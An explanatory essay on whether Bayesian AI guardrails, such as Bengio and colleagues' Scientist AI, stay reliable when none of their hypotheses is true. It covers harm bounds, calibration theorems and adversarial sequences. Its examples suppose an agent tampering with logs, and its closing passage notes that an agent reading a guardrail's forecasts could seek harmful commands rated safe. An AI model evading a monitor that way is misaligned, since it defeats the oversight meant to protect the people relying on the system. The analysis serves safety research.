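# Calibration guarantees for predictors that do not assume realizability

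## What is realizability, and why do Bayesian safety arguments assume it?

Realizability is the assumption that the process generating the data is one of the hypotheses a learner considers, and that the learner gave that hypothesis a positive probability before seeing any data. If every hypothesis in the learner's set is false, the assumption fails, which is called misspecification. The usual proofs that a Bayesian learner ends up predicting well rely on realizability. The assumption is easy to accept for a program that forecasts coin tosses, but hard to defend for one that models a world much larger than itself. This raises the question of what can still be guaranteed about such a program's forecasts.

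Three bodies of theory give guarantees without assuming realizability. Online calibration makes forecasts match observed frequencies on any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses. Multicalibration and the related property of outcome indistinguishability require this match within many overlapping groups and against many tests. Conformal prediction turns a predictor's outputs into sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate, provided the order of the data carries no information. All three matter for AI safety because one prominent safety plan relies on a Bayesian predictor with no goals of its own to judge whether other systems' actions are dangerous.

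### Forecasts, posteriors and calibration

A forecaster is a person or program that attaches probabilities to events before learning how they turn out. A Bayesian forecaster works through hypotheses, or theories, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation. It begins with a prior, a set of weights on the theories that add up to one. When data arrive, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability which that theory gave to the data, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. The new weights are the posterior:

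P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A Bayesian predictor forecasts a new event by averaging its theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose it considers two theories about a coin, that it is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time, and starts by giving them equal weight. After three heads, the posterior puts about 85% on the biased coin, and the forecast for another head is 84%. If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, neither theory is true, and no amount of data will add the true one to the set.

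Calibration is a different kind of standard because it refers only to forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events to which it gave a 30% chance occur, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. For each forecast value, there is an absolute gap between the sum of the forecasts with that value and the number of those events that occurred. The calibration error is the sum of these gaps.

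Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on each of ten days. On five days the forecast is 20%, and it rains on two of them. On the other five the forecast is 60%, and it rains on three. The 20% forecasts sum to 1 against two rainy days, a gap of 1. The 60% forecasts sum to 3 against three rainy days, a gap of 0. The gaps add up to a calibration error of 1, or an average of 0.1 over T = 10 rounds. This calculation uses only forecasts and outcomes, with no theory or "true probability" of rain, so it may be possible to guarantee calibration even when realizability fails.

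### A predictor without goals, used as a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "Scientist AI" as an alternative to AI agents. The paper divides agency into goals, intelligence and the means to act, and argues that a system needs all three to cause a loss of human control. The Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and its only "actions" are computing probabilities. It is a non-agentic predictor that answers questions about the world and is not trained to bring about any outcome.

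The proposal by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the posterior average over those theories. A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, so a theory ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. Bengio and colleagues want a posterior for safety reasons. Two explanations may fit the data equally well while only one of them implies that some action is harmful. A posterior keeps both, whereas ordinary training can settle on the wrong one, which leads to a confident mistake about harm.

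One use they foresee for such a predictor is as a guardrail, a check that blocks a proposed action or answer when the predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. For example, an AI agent might run a company's servers and propose commands one at a time, where someone has defined the harm as the permanent loss of customer records. Before each command runs, the guardrail forecasts the probability that it will cause that harm, and blocks the command if the forecast is above 1%.

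If this guardrail is calibrated, about one in 200 of the commands it assigns a 0.5% risk will do the damage. Calibration only describes these commands as a group, while the Bayesian safety arguments are meant to establish a stronger guarantee, an upper limit on the true risk of each individual command.

### From a surviving truth to a bound on harm

The idea appeared informally in February 2024 in Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which proposed rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. The correct hypothesis is plausible, since it explains the data as well as anything can. So if no plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, the correct one does not either.

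Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned the rule into theorems. They introduce it with a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which, and the others may outvote that member. The most pessimistic member's estimate of harm cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's. The theorems apply the same reasoning to theories with unequal weights, but include a theory's pessimistic estimate only if the theory has gained some credibility.

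The easier case is when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the list of theories is finite or countably infinite, no two theories are the same distribution, and the truth has positive prior weight, then the posterior weight of the truth tends to 1 with probability one. This result goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the truth's weight to a rival's by the relative entropy between the two distributions, which is positive whenever they differ. These gains accumulate, so the truth eventually outweighs every rival.

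The step to harm takes two lines of algebra. For a proposed action, multiply each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and pick the theory with the largest product. Call this the cautious theory, with weight w and harm probability h, and write w\* and h\* for the weight and harm probability of the truth. By the way we picked it, w × h ≥ w\* × h\*. Once the truth has the largest weight, w\* ≥ w, and therefore

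w\* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w\* × h\*

Cancelling w\* leaves h ≥ h\*, so the cautious theory's harm probability is at least the true one. A guardrail that blocks every action with h above 1% therefore blocks every action whose true risk is above 1%.

The bound holds only "from some point on", and the theorem does not give that point. The last step also divides by w\*, the weight of the truth. If the truth is missing from the set, w\* is zero and the argument gives no bound.

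The data a guardrail on a server receives are not independent draws from one distribution, because the agent learns, the software changes, and which commands run depends on which ones the guardrail blocked earlier. Without independence, the posterior need not concentrate on the true hypothesis, since another hypothesis may make the same predictions about everything that happens to come up. Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker but still useful result, that the posterior weight on the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall close to zero.

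The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which grows as that hypothesis loses credibility. If the true hypothesis generates the data, this reciprocal is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never above its present value. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that the probability of such a process ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight. An example in the paper shows that this bound can't be improved in general.

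This floor gives two upper bounds on the probability of harm, both of which hold with probability at least 1 − δ at all times and for every proposed action. The weaker bound takes the largest product of weight and harm probability, as before, and divides it by δ times the true theory's prior weight. The stronger bound uses a shortlist, which ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays on the shortlist, so the highest harm probability on the shortlist is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

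### What the guarantee costs

If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and the server guardrail's operator accepts a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, then α must be below 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸.

Under the weaker bound, the guardrail has to divide each theory's weight times its harm probability by 10⁻⁸, so it can pass a command at the 1% threshold only if that product is at most 10⁻¹⁰ for every theory. Bengio and colleagues note that this bound can be far above 1, where it carries no information.

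Under the stronger bound, any theory with a hundred-millionth of the total weight is on the shortlist and can block the command by itself. In a posterior average, the same theory would add only 0.000001 percentage points to the forecast, even if it gave disaster a probability of 1. The proof limits the shortlist to roughly ln(1/w₁)/α theories, where w₁ is the weight of the leading theory. With w₁ at 1% and α at 10⁻⁸, the limit is about 460 million. The actual number may be much smaller if the data are decisive, but for every command the guardrail has to search the whole shortlist for the theory that gives harm the highest probability.

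A prior of 10⁻⁶ is also optimistic. If the prior halves with each bit of description, a theory with that prior is only 20 bits long, less than three characters of ordinary text. A theory of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, has a prior near 10⁻³⁰¹, and α would have to be below 10⁻³⁰³. The operator doesn't know how small to make α, because the truth's prior depends on how long a description it needs. In practice, the choice of α determines how complex a truth the guarantee will cover.

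The long shortlist has a benefit besides the bound. Suppose two theories agree on every observation so far. In one, the logs show harm when harm has occurred, and in the other, they show harm only when the logging system reports it. No data can distinguish the theories while the logging works, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. With a small enough α, both are very likely to remain on the shortlist. If tampering with the logs counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first tampering attempt without any earlier example. A forecaster that used only one theory could not be relied on to do this.

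### The exploding bandit

To see how caution trades off against usefulness, Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a 10-armed bandit, a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks an arm and receives a random reward. Each arm had ten binary features, and a hidden ten-bit string determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both its features and the hidden string had a 1, and each reward included normal noise with variance one. The agent treated each of the 1,024 possible strings as a theory and gave them all equal weight at the start.

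The harm was an explosion, which ended the episode whenever a reward exceeded a threshold set near the average reward expected from the best arm. Otherwise, the episode ended after 25 steps or once the guardrail had rejected every arm, whichever came first. This setup intentionally puts reward and safety in conflict, since the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

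The researchers compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, at several rejection thresholds. The first used the cautious theory from the independent-draws theorem, although the theorem's assumptions did not hold here. The second used the shortlist, with several values of α. The third averaged over the posterior. The fourth was given the hidden string, which the others lacked, so it used the true probability of an explosion.

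With α close to 0, the shortlist guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at permissive thresholds, because the most alarming theory on a long shortlist usually overstates the risk. The agent rarely died but earned little. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as conservative. With α close to 1, the shortlist guardrail rejected few arms, and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, after which early deaths began to reduce it. With α in the middle range, the shortlist guardrail did about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse on both safety and reward. It therefore had no clear practical advantage over the posterior average, even though only the shortlist guardrail has a theorem behind it.

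Even the cheating guardrail lost most of its protection at a rejection threshold of 10%, because risk accumulates over repeated actions, not because of ignorance. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion is 93%. Likewise, 25 commands that each carry the 1% risk permitted by the server guardrail create a 22% chance of losing the records.

A second run, with arms picked at random and no rejections, checked how often the shortlist's estimate was at least as high as the arm's true chance of exploding. This happened more often than the theorem requires, and much more often at larger α, but the safer arms accounted for the good overall rate. For arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%, which are the ones a guardrail is meant to catch, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because with a prior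 of 1/1,024 on each string it guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024. For 99% confidence, α must be below about 0.00001.

The experiment can only show how much performance is lost to caution when realizability holds, because the hidden string was always one of the 1,024 that the guardrail considered, and the experimenters knew its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues recognize that a real deployment may not meet these conditions. One of their open problems is to find a version of the bounds that works with partial theories, like the stories cautious people tell about what could go wrong, and so doesn't need positive prior weight on one correct model of everything.

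### The requirement, stated outright

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest safety argument so far for the Scientist AI, and it still assumes realizability, now as a numbered requirement. Its predictor estimates the probability that a statement in natural language, mathematics or code is true. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so a web page asserting X is entered as "this source asserted X", and the predictor has to infer whether X is true. The theories are causal models, programs that specify how each variable depends on others and on chance.

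They require at least one model to be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it reproduces the true probability distribution. They also require the prior to give every model positive weight, and the two conditions together are realizability. This standard of correctness is strict because the true distribution covers every variable in the framework, including which observations enter the dataset. A model that is right about everything except one rare fault in a storage system is therefore not correct.

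The defence of assuming realizability is that programs of unrestricted length can express an enormous range of models. This range includes every known scientific model, by the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. A preference for short programs gives long ones less weight but does not exclude any.

This is a good answer to the objection that the class is too narrow, since few statistical models contain all of known science. It does not establish realizability, though, because being able to express every scientific model written so far does not show that programs can express the process that generates the data, unless the world follows a computable law. Many physicists would accept that it does, but the Church–Turing thesis is about calculation and does not imply it. Even if the class contains the right theory,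 that is of limited help to a system that has to find it among infinitely many others.

The 2026 argument relies on realizability less obviously than the harm bounds do. Its central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and the factor by which training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, partly because they forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers. The derivation of this bound does not require any model to be correct.

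But a predictor counts as "dangerous" only if, according to the exact posterior, deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a fixed amount compared with giving no answers. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a rise of about 2.3.) Harm that the posterior does not predict is left out of the calculation. The paper states that its theorems show safety relative to the posterior, not to the truth, and leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which likewise describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

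In the server guardrail example, suppose a command wipes the backups through a fault that no theory in the set describes, and the risk under the posterior is 0.1%. A predictor that matches the posterior also reports 0.1%, so the guardrail lets the command through and the records are lost. The predictor still counts as honest under the theorem's definition, and may well count as safe. Connecting safety under the posterior to safety in the world requires realizability and data informative enough to single out the right model.

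### A predictor smaller than its world

The obvious objection to realizability is that a predictor with limited memory and time seems unable to store a complete model of the world, or to find one even if it could store it. The predictor runs on a computer that is part of the world, so a complete model would have to include that computer, its predictions and whatever people do after reading them.

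Holding the model is the less serious difficulty, because a theory can be far shorter than what it describes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page while strong play takes a large neural network, and they make the same point about the equations of physics. The other difficulty, known as embedded agency, is that the predictor is part of what it predicts. The 2026 paper addresses this by giving each released prediction its own variable and treating its release as an intervention from outside. The predictor can then reason about the effects of its answers without circularity.

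However, short laws are not enough to answer questions. Calculating the probability that a command deletes the backups from the equations of physics would also take a description of the servers and more computation than any computer could finish. The 2025 paper acknowledges that, with limited computing power, an approximate posterior will come to prefer the rules of chemistry to quantum mechanics for large molecules, and biology to chemistry for living things, because it can get answers from those theories. Human science works the same way, and works well, but these theories are approximations and strictly speaking false. The harm bounds require weight on the true theory, while a working system would put most of its weight on these approximations.

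Finding the model is harder still. The 2025 paper compares the search to that of a visually impaired person looking for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter, who can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. Bengio had earlier identified missing hypotheses as the really serious danger. Taking a false theory seriously only makes the system too cautious, but missing a true one can make it confidently wrong about harm. Sampling from the network will not reveal the omission, because the network almost never generates a theory to which it gives almost no weight. His remedy is to have the system consider every theory in the human literature, so that it misses only what people have also missed. That would help a good deal with harms that somebody already understands, but little with a fault that nobody has thought of.

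In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address a version of the objection that says exact Bayesian inference is intractable and data are finite, shifting and sometimes produced by an adversary. They reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that short of this limit the system should leave a margin for error and decline to answer when its uncertainty is large. For example, if the computed forecast is known to lie within 0.4 percentage points of the exact posterior with high probability, a guardrail that blocks commands at 0.6% lets through only those to which the exact posterior gives less than 1%, except in the few cases where the error exceeds 0.4 points. Declining to answer is safe if doing nothing is safe, which they explicitly assume.

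This is a sound way to handle limited computation if someone can supply the 0.4-point figure, but the paper leaves measuring that error to future work. The margin doesn't protect against a failure of realizability, because it covers only the gap between the computed forecast and the exact posterior. More computation shrinks that gap, but the posterior can remain just as far from the truth. The posterior can also be very confident when all its theories are wrong, so the rule about declining to answer may not be triggered. For example, if every theory in the set assigns a 0.1% risk to the command that wipes the backups, the exact posterior does too, and a guardrail that has lowered its threshold from 1% to 0.6% still lets the command run.

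## What happens to a Bayesian predictor when none of its hypotheses is true?

Bayes' rule gives no signal when every hypothesis is false, because the weights still add up to one. If the data are independent draws from one distribution, the weight gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth, where the measure of distance is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis h it is

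D(p, h) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / h(x) )

with the sum running over all possible outcomes x. It is zero when the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise. The steady gains that would carry a true hypothesis past its rivals now go to the closest one, since each observation on average moves the logarithm of the ratio between two hypotheses' weights by the difference between their relative entropies.

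Suppose a predictor considers only a fair coin and a 90% coin, when the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time. Both hypotheses miss by 20 percentage points, but the fair coin is closer in relative entropy, at 0.08 against 0.15, because tails are three times as common as the 90% hypothesis predicts. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the data are about 1,260 times as likely under the fair coin as under the 90% coin. The predictor then forecasts about 50%, and more data will make it more confident that the coin is fair.

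### Closest does not mean safe

Berk (1966) proved an early version of this result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that may have several members, and it need not converge within that set. Berk (1970) gave conditions under which it converges to a single point in *Consistency a Posteriori*.

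*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example of a predictor that fails to settle. The predictor has two theories, that a coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair, so the theories are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the ratio of the 80% theory's weight to the 20% theory's weight by four, and each tail divides it by four, so the logarithm of the ratio follows a random walk. After n tosses, with probability at least 0.32, one theory's weight has fallen to about 2 to the power −√n/2 or lower, which is 2⁻⁵⁰ after 10,000 tosses. The predictor then puts almost all its weight on the other theory, even though that theory is no better, and may later favor the first just as strongly.

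Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. The posterior still concentrates near the closest hypothesis if the prior puts enough weight near it and the model is not too complex. These two conditions also determine how fast the posterior concentrates. In one of their examples, a statistician who fits a curve and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed can still recover the right curve.

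Bengio and colleagues note that their result for independent data can be adapted to cases where the true theory is not among the hypotheses, by replacing it with the set of theories closest to it. The same substitution in the harm bound limits only the harm that a closest theory predicts. The real risk may be far higher, so a guardrail can't rely on this bound.

Suppose one kind of server command destroys records 2% of the time, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold should block it. Theory A puts the risk at 0.5% and is right about everything else. Theory B has the right risk but assigns a 60% chance to an unrelated routine event that happens half the time. A's relative entropy is about 0.013 per command and B's is about 0.020, so over a long log of such commands the posterior concentrates on A and the guardrail lets the command through. This happens because relative entropy averages over everything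 in the data and gives no extra weight to the outcomes that matter for safety.

### A forecaster that looks calibrated

In that example, anyone who counted the losses would find the error. Dependence between observations can produce a larger error that an ordinary calibration check misses. The model in question, which Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, discusses, treats a sequence of 0s and 1s as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown chance of landing 1. If every value of that chance is equally likely at the start, the forecast after n tosses with r ones is

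(r + 1) / (n + 2)

Now suppose the sequence is a Markov chain, in which each value depends only on the one before, and it repeats the last value 90% of the time. Over a long run, half the values are 1s, so the forecast settles at 50%. The posterior for the unknown chance of a 1 also narrows, and its standard deviation falls from about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 values to 0.16 after 100,000. This posterior is overconfident even about the long-run share of 1s, because the values come in runs, which makes the standard deviation of the share in 1,000 values about three times what the model implies.

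Almost every forecast is wrong by about 40 percentage points, even though the calibration record looks excellent. Nearly all the forecasts are close to 50%, and about half the outcomes are 1s, but the true rate is 90% after a 1 and 10% after a 0. If a 1 stood for a failed nightly backup, an operator checking the morning after a failure would see a forecast of about 50% for that night, when the true risk was 90%.

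Dawid points out that ordinary calibration is a poor test of the coin-toss model, since the model passes on any sequence in which the share of 1s approaches a limit. Checking calibration only on the tosses that follow a 1 exposes the failure, but someone has to think of that check.

### When half the data are too easy

Statisticians would not use a coin-toss model on data with obvious runs, but they often use linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features plus random noise. Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian predictors can also fail when they use this model.

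In the main experiment, the predictor could use up to 50 features, of which only the first four mattered. For about half the data points, chosen by a fair coin, all the features and the outcome were exactly zero. The remaining points had normal noise. The model wrongly assumed that all points were equally noisy, but the setup otherwise helped the predictor. The model contained the correct weights and the correct average noise level, the prior favoured simple models, and the all-zero points lay exactly on the line that the predictor was supposed to find.

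With up to about 100 data points, the Bayesian predictor's squared error was roughly three times that of the best model in its set. The posterior favoured models with far too many features, and the predictor underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but it needed more data when the researchers allowed 100 features instead of 50. When they removed the easy points and made the model correct, Bayesian prediction worked very well and the extra features did no harm.

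Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. The example still makes the concentration theorems less reassuring. Those theorems need stronger conditions when the model is wrong, and a predictor can stay far from the best hypothesis for a long time before converging to it.

### Tempering the posterior

Their proposed repair is to let the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the probability that each theory gave to the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

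P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)^η

With η = 1 this update is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the predictor never learns. In the earlier example of a fair coin against a 90% coin, three heads put 85% of the weight on the biased coin under Bayes' rule, and 67% with η = 0.4.

Their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and, at each step, computes the expected loss from predicting the next outcome with a single theory drawn at random from the current tempered posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. It uses a single theory because an average of theories can predict well even when most of them predict badly. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes usually chose an η near 0.4. Its error with 2n data points was about what it achieved with n points under a correct model, which is as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost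 no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Tempering helps a predictor find the best hypothesis it has, but doesn't improve that hypothesis. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that once the posterior has concentrated, the choice of η has almost no effect on predictions. The choice can matter a good deal in small samples, but in large ones every fixed η leads to the same closest hypothesis. If that hypothesis is miscalibrated, the tempered forecast is too.

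On the sticky chain, a tempered coin-toss forecaster predicts (ηr + 1)/(ηn + 2), which also tends to 50%. Setting η to 1/9 would triple the width of the posterior so that it accurately reflected the uncertainty about the long-run share of 1s, but the forecast after a 1 would still be 50%.

There is also no settled way to choose the learning rate η. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compared selection methods on a regression with one relevant variable left out. The rate chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant as the sample size n grew, while the rate chosen by Bayesian cross-validation shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. Another proposal compares the observed data with data simulated from the posterior, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this comparison cannot distinguish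 between learning rates on the standard Gaussian linear model. A single rate may also not suit every parameter. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments with misspecified models of count data, changing the rate affected the reliability of the uncertainty intervals more for some parameters than for others.

Another repair is to choose the weights so that the weighted average of the theories predicts well, whereas Bayes' rule, tempered or not, weights each theory by its own predictions. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) do this in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The weight still gathers on a true theory if there is one, but otherwise it can stay spread out however much data arrive. For the 70% coin, this method would tend towards equal weights on the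 50% and 90% theories, and so towards the correct forecast of 70%. It would not fix the forecasts for the sticky chain, because every coin-toss theory gives the same forecast after a 1 as after a 0, and so does any average of them.

### A guarantee that survives

One Bayesian guarantee holds for any data, even when none of the hypotheses is true. It concerns log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A 50% forecast results in a loss of 0.69 nats whether or not the event happens, while assigning 1% to an event that then happens results in a loss of 4.6 nats.

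Let M be the Bayesian mixture, the prior-weighted average of all the hypotheses, and let h be any hypothesis with prior weight w. For every sequence of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ,

M(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ w × h(x₁, …, xₙ)

−ln M(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ −ln h(x₁, …, xₙ) + ln(1/w)

The first line holds because M is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w × h. The second takes the negative logarithm of both sides. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities forecast for each outcome that occurred, so its negative logarithm is the total log loss. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is and whoever chose it. Grünwald and van Ommen cite Andrew Barron's 1998 version for average losses and stress that it holds even if the model is completely wrong.

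For a hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most about 69 nats, which averages 0.00007 nats per forecast over a million forecasts. The harm bounds required the truth to have prior weight, but here w is the prior weight of whichever hypothesis does well, even if it is a crude approximation.

The bound also limits confident mistakes when a good hypothesis is available. If a hypothesis with that prior predicted every outcome with certainty and was always right, the mixture could assign the actual outcome a probability below 0.1% at most ten times, because each such mistake adds at least 6.9 nats to its log loss. Ten may still be too many if each mistake results in the loss of a database.

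The bound does not imply calibration, because it only compares the mixture with its own hypotheses. On the 70% coin, the mixture of the fair and 90% theories has almost the same log loss as the fair coin, as the bound guarantees, but heads follows its 50% forecasts 70% of the time. On the sticky chain, the mixture matches the best coin-toss theory, at about 0.69 nats per toss, while a forecaster using the chain's rule would lose only 0.33.

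Low log loss can even hide bad predictions. In the regression experiment, the Bayesian mixture had a lower total log loss than the best single hypothesis for roughly the first 100 points, the same period in which its squared error was so large. It predicted the easy points with very little spread, which reduced its log loss by more than the wrong curve increased it elsewhere. At about 90 points, the probability of a lead as large as the mixture's was below e⁻³⁰ under the model's own prior, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen treat this as a symptom of misspecification.

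### A forecaster certain of its own calibration

Dawid showed that the rules of Bayesian reasoning conflict with the natural remedy for a forecaster whose 50% forecasts come true 70% of the time, which is to start saying 70%. The conflict starts from a theorem about the beliefs of a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities all come from a single joint distribution over everything that might happen.

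Imagine that such a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and learns the result before the next forecast. Someone picks test days using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knows when making the forecast, such as picking days with a forecast near 30% or days that follow rain. Under the forecaster's own distribution, it is certain that if the rule picks infinitely many days, the gap between the share of rainy days among them and their average forecast shrinks to zero.

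The proof uses the error on each test day, which is the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the forecast. Given the past, the forecaster expects this error to be zero. Dividing the error on the kth test day by k and adding up the results therefore gives a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The kth term has an expected square of at most 1/(4k²), so the expected square of the total never exceeds π²/24, and the total converges to a finite value by the martingale convergence theorem. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average of the errors tends to zero.

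The proof uses no facts about the weather, so the theorem describes only the forecaster's beliefs. The coin-toss forecaster is certain that its forecasts will match the frequency of 1s after a 1, but it is wrong when the data come from the sticky chain.

Suppose rain has followed only 20% of a Bayesian forecaster's 30% forecasts. Someone else who reads the forecasts may sensibly treat 30% as 20%, but the forecaster can't, because its 30% is already conditioned on all its information, including this record. Replacing it with 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same information.

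Dawid gives a sharper example using medians. Each day a forecaster names a temperature that it believes the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. A coherent forecaster must then regard the results as independent tosses of a fair coin. Even if 80% of the maximums over many years exceed the named temperatures, it must attribute this to chance and expect only half to exceed them from now on.

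A broad prior reduces the problem. If the coin-toss forecaster had given some weight to sticky chains, ordinary updating would soon have led it to forecast 90% after a 1. But a coherent forecaster cannot make a correction that its prior did not allow for, and under misspecification it may need one.

Dawid found this hard to accept. Forecasters are often miscalibrated in practice, and Cromwell's rule, a sensible principle named by Dennis Lindley, forbids assigning zero probability to anything that could happen. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distribution as they would any statistical system, using it while it works and changing it when its record is bad, even though the change is incoherent. He saw no dilemma for a system that somebody built, such as a medical diagnosis program, because nobody regarded it as infallible. The same applies to a guardrail. But Dawid conceded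 that the incoherent procedure is not guaranteed to improve calibration.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, was less troubled. Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other, not that they match the world. A full joint distribution would already specify how to respond to every possible record, so no record that appears would be a reason to depart from it. And no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about an infinite limit. This defends coherence as a standard of consistency, but it relies on a distribution that accounts for every future discovery, which Kadane agreed is beyond human ability to specify.

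### No visible forecast is safe on every sequence

Dawid had left open whether some prior might be broad enough to correct itself whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. For any prior, we can construct a process in which the true chance of rain depends on the prior's forecast. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the true chance is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast, and if the forecast is a higher number x, the true chance is 1 − x. A 30% forecast then means an 80% chance of rain, and a 70% forecast means a 30% chance. The true chance never equals the forecast, so when a forecast value keeps recurring, the frequency of rain on those occasions approaches a different number.

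Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simpler version that requires neither chance nor a Bayesian forecaster. An adversary sees each day's forecast and makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast therefore misses the outcome by at least 50 percentage points, and the errors at any one forecast value all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. The average calibration error is at least 0.5 after any number of days. No forecaster whose forecasts are visible in advance can be calibrated on every sequence, but the argument doesn't apply to one that draws its forecasts at random and hides the draw until the outcome is fixed.

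The dispute then turned to how much such sequences matter. Belot recounts that Mark Schervish proved in 1985 that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, and that uncountably many sequences each defeat every forecasting method a computer could run. Dawid replied that this second group must be sparse in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the whole group probability zero.

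Belot's answer uses a different, topological sense of "sparse". Two players take turns extending a string of 0s and 1s by as many digits as they like. The first wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting infinite sequence, and the second wants it to fail. On each turn, the second player copies the adversary until the average error on either low or high forecasts passes 0.25, then hands over. If the first player has built a perfect record over a million days, the second needs at most about another million to ruin it. The second player can do this on every turn, so the error never converges to zero. Because the second player has a winning strategy, a theorem of John Oxtoby implies that the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds form a "meagre" set, the topologist's term for a negligible one. Belot concludes that failure is typical, and that it is odd to make certainty of success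 a requirement of rationality when success is so rare.

Both notions of rarity have weaknesses. Topological typicality is a poor guide to the sequences a forecaster will meet. In the same game, the second player could keep the share of 1s swinging between 10% and 90% by playing long runs of 1s and 0s on alternate turns, so a typical sequence in this sense has no long-run frequency. Real weather records do not behave this way. Dawid's reply is persuasive for sequences that defeat every computable forecaster, because the world would have to be very strange to produce one. It should not reassure any particular forecaster, because the coin-toss prior also gives probability zero to the kind of sequence that the sticky chain produces, and sticky chains are common.

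Belot attributes to Schervish the pragmatic reply that calibration over an infinite run is remote from any practical question, and accepts it as far as working statisticians are concerned. This reply makes theorems about limits less worrying. But the coin-toss forecaster's error on the sticky chain shows up within a few dozen tosses, and the adversary's strategy works from the first day. An AI agent that can read a guardrail's forecasts before choosing its commands might be able to use a similar strategy, by looking for harmful commands that the guardrail rates as safe.

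## How can a forecaster be calibrated on every possible sequence?

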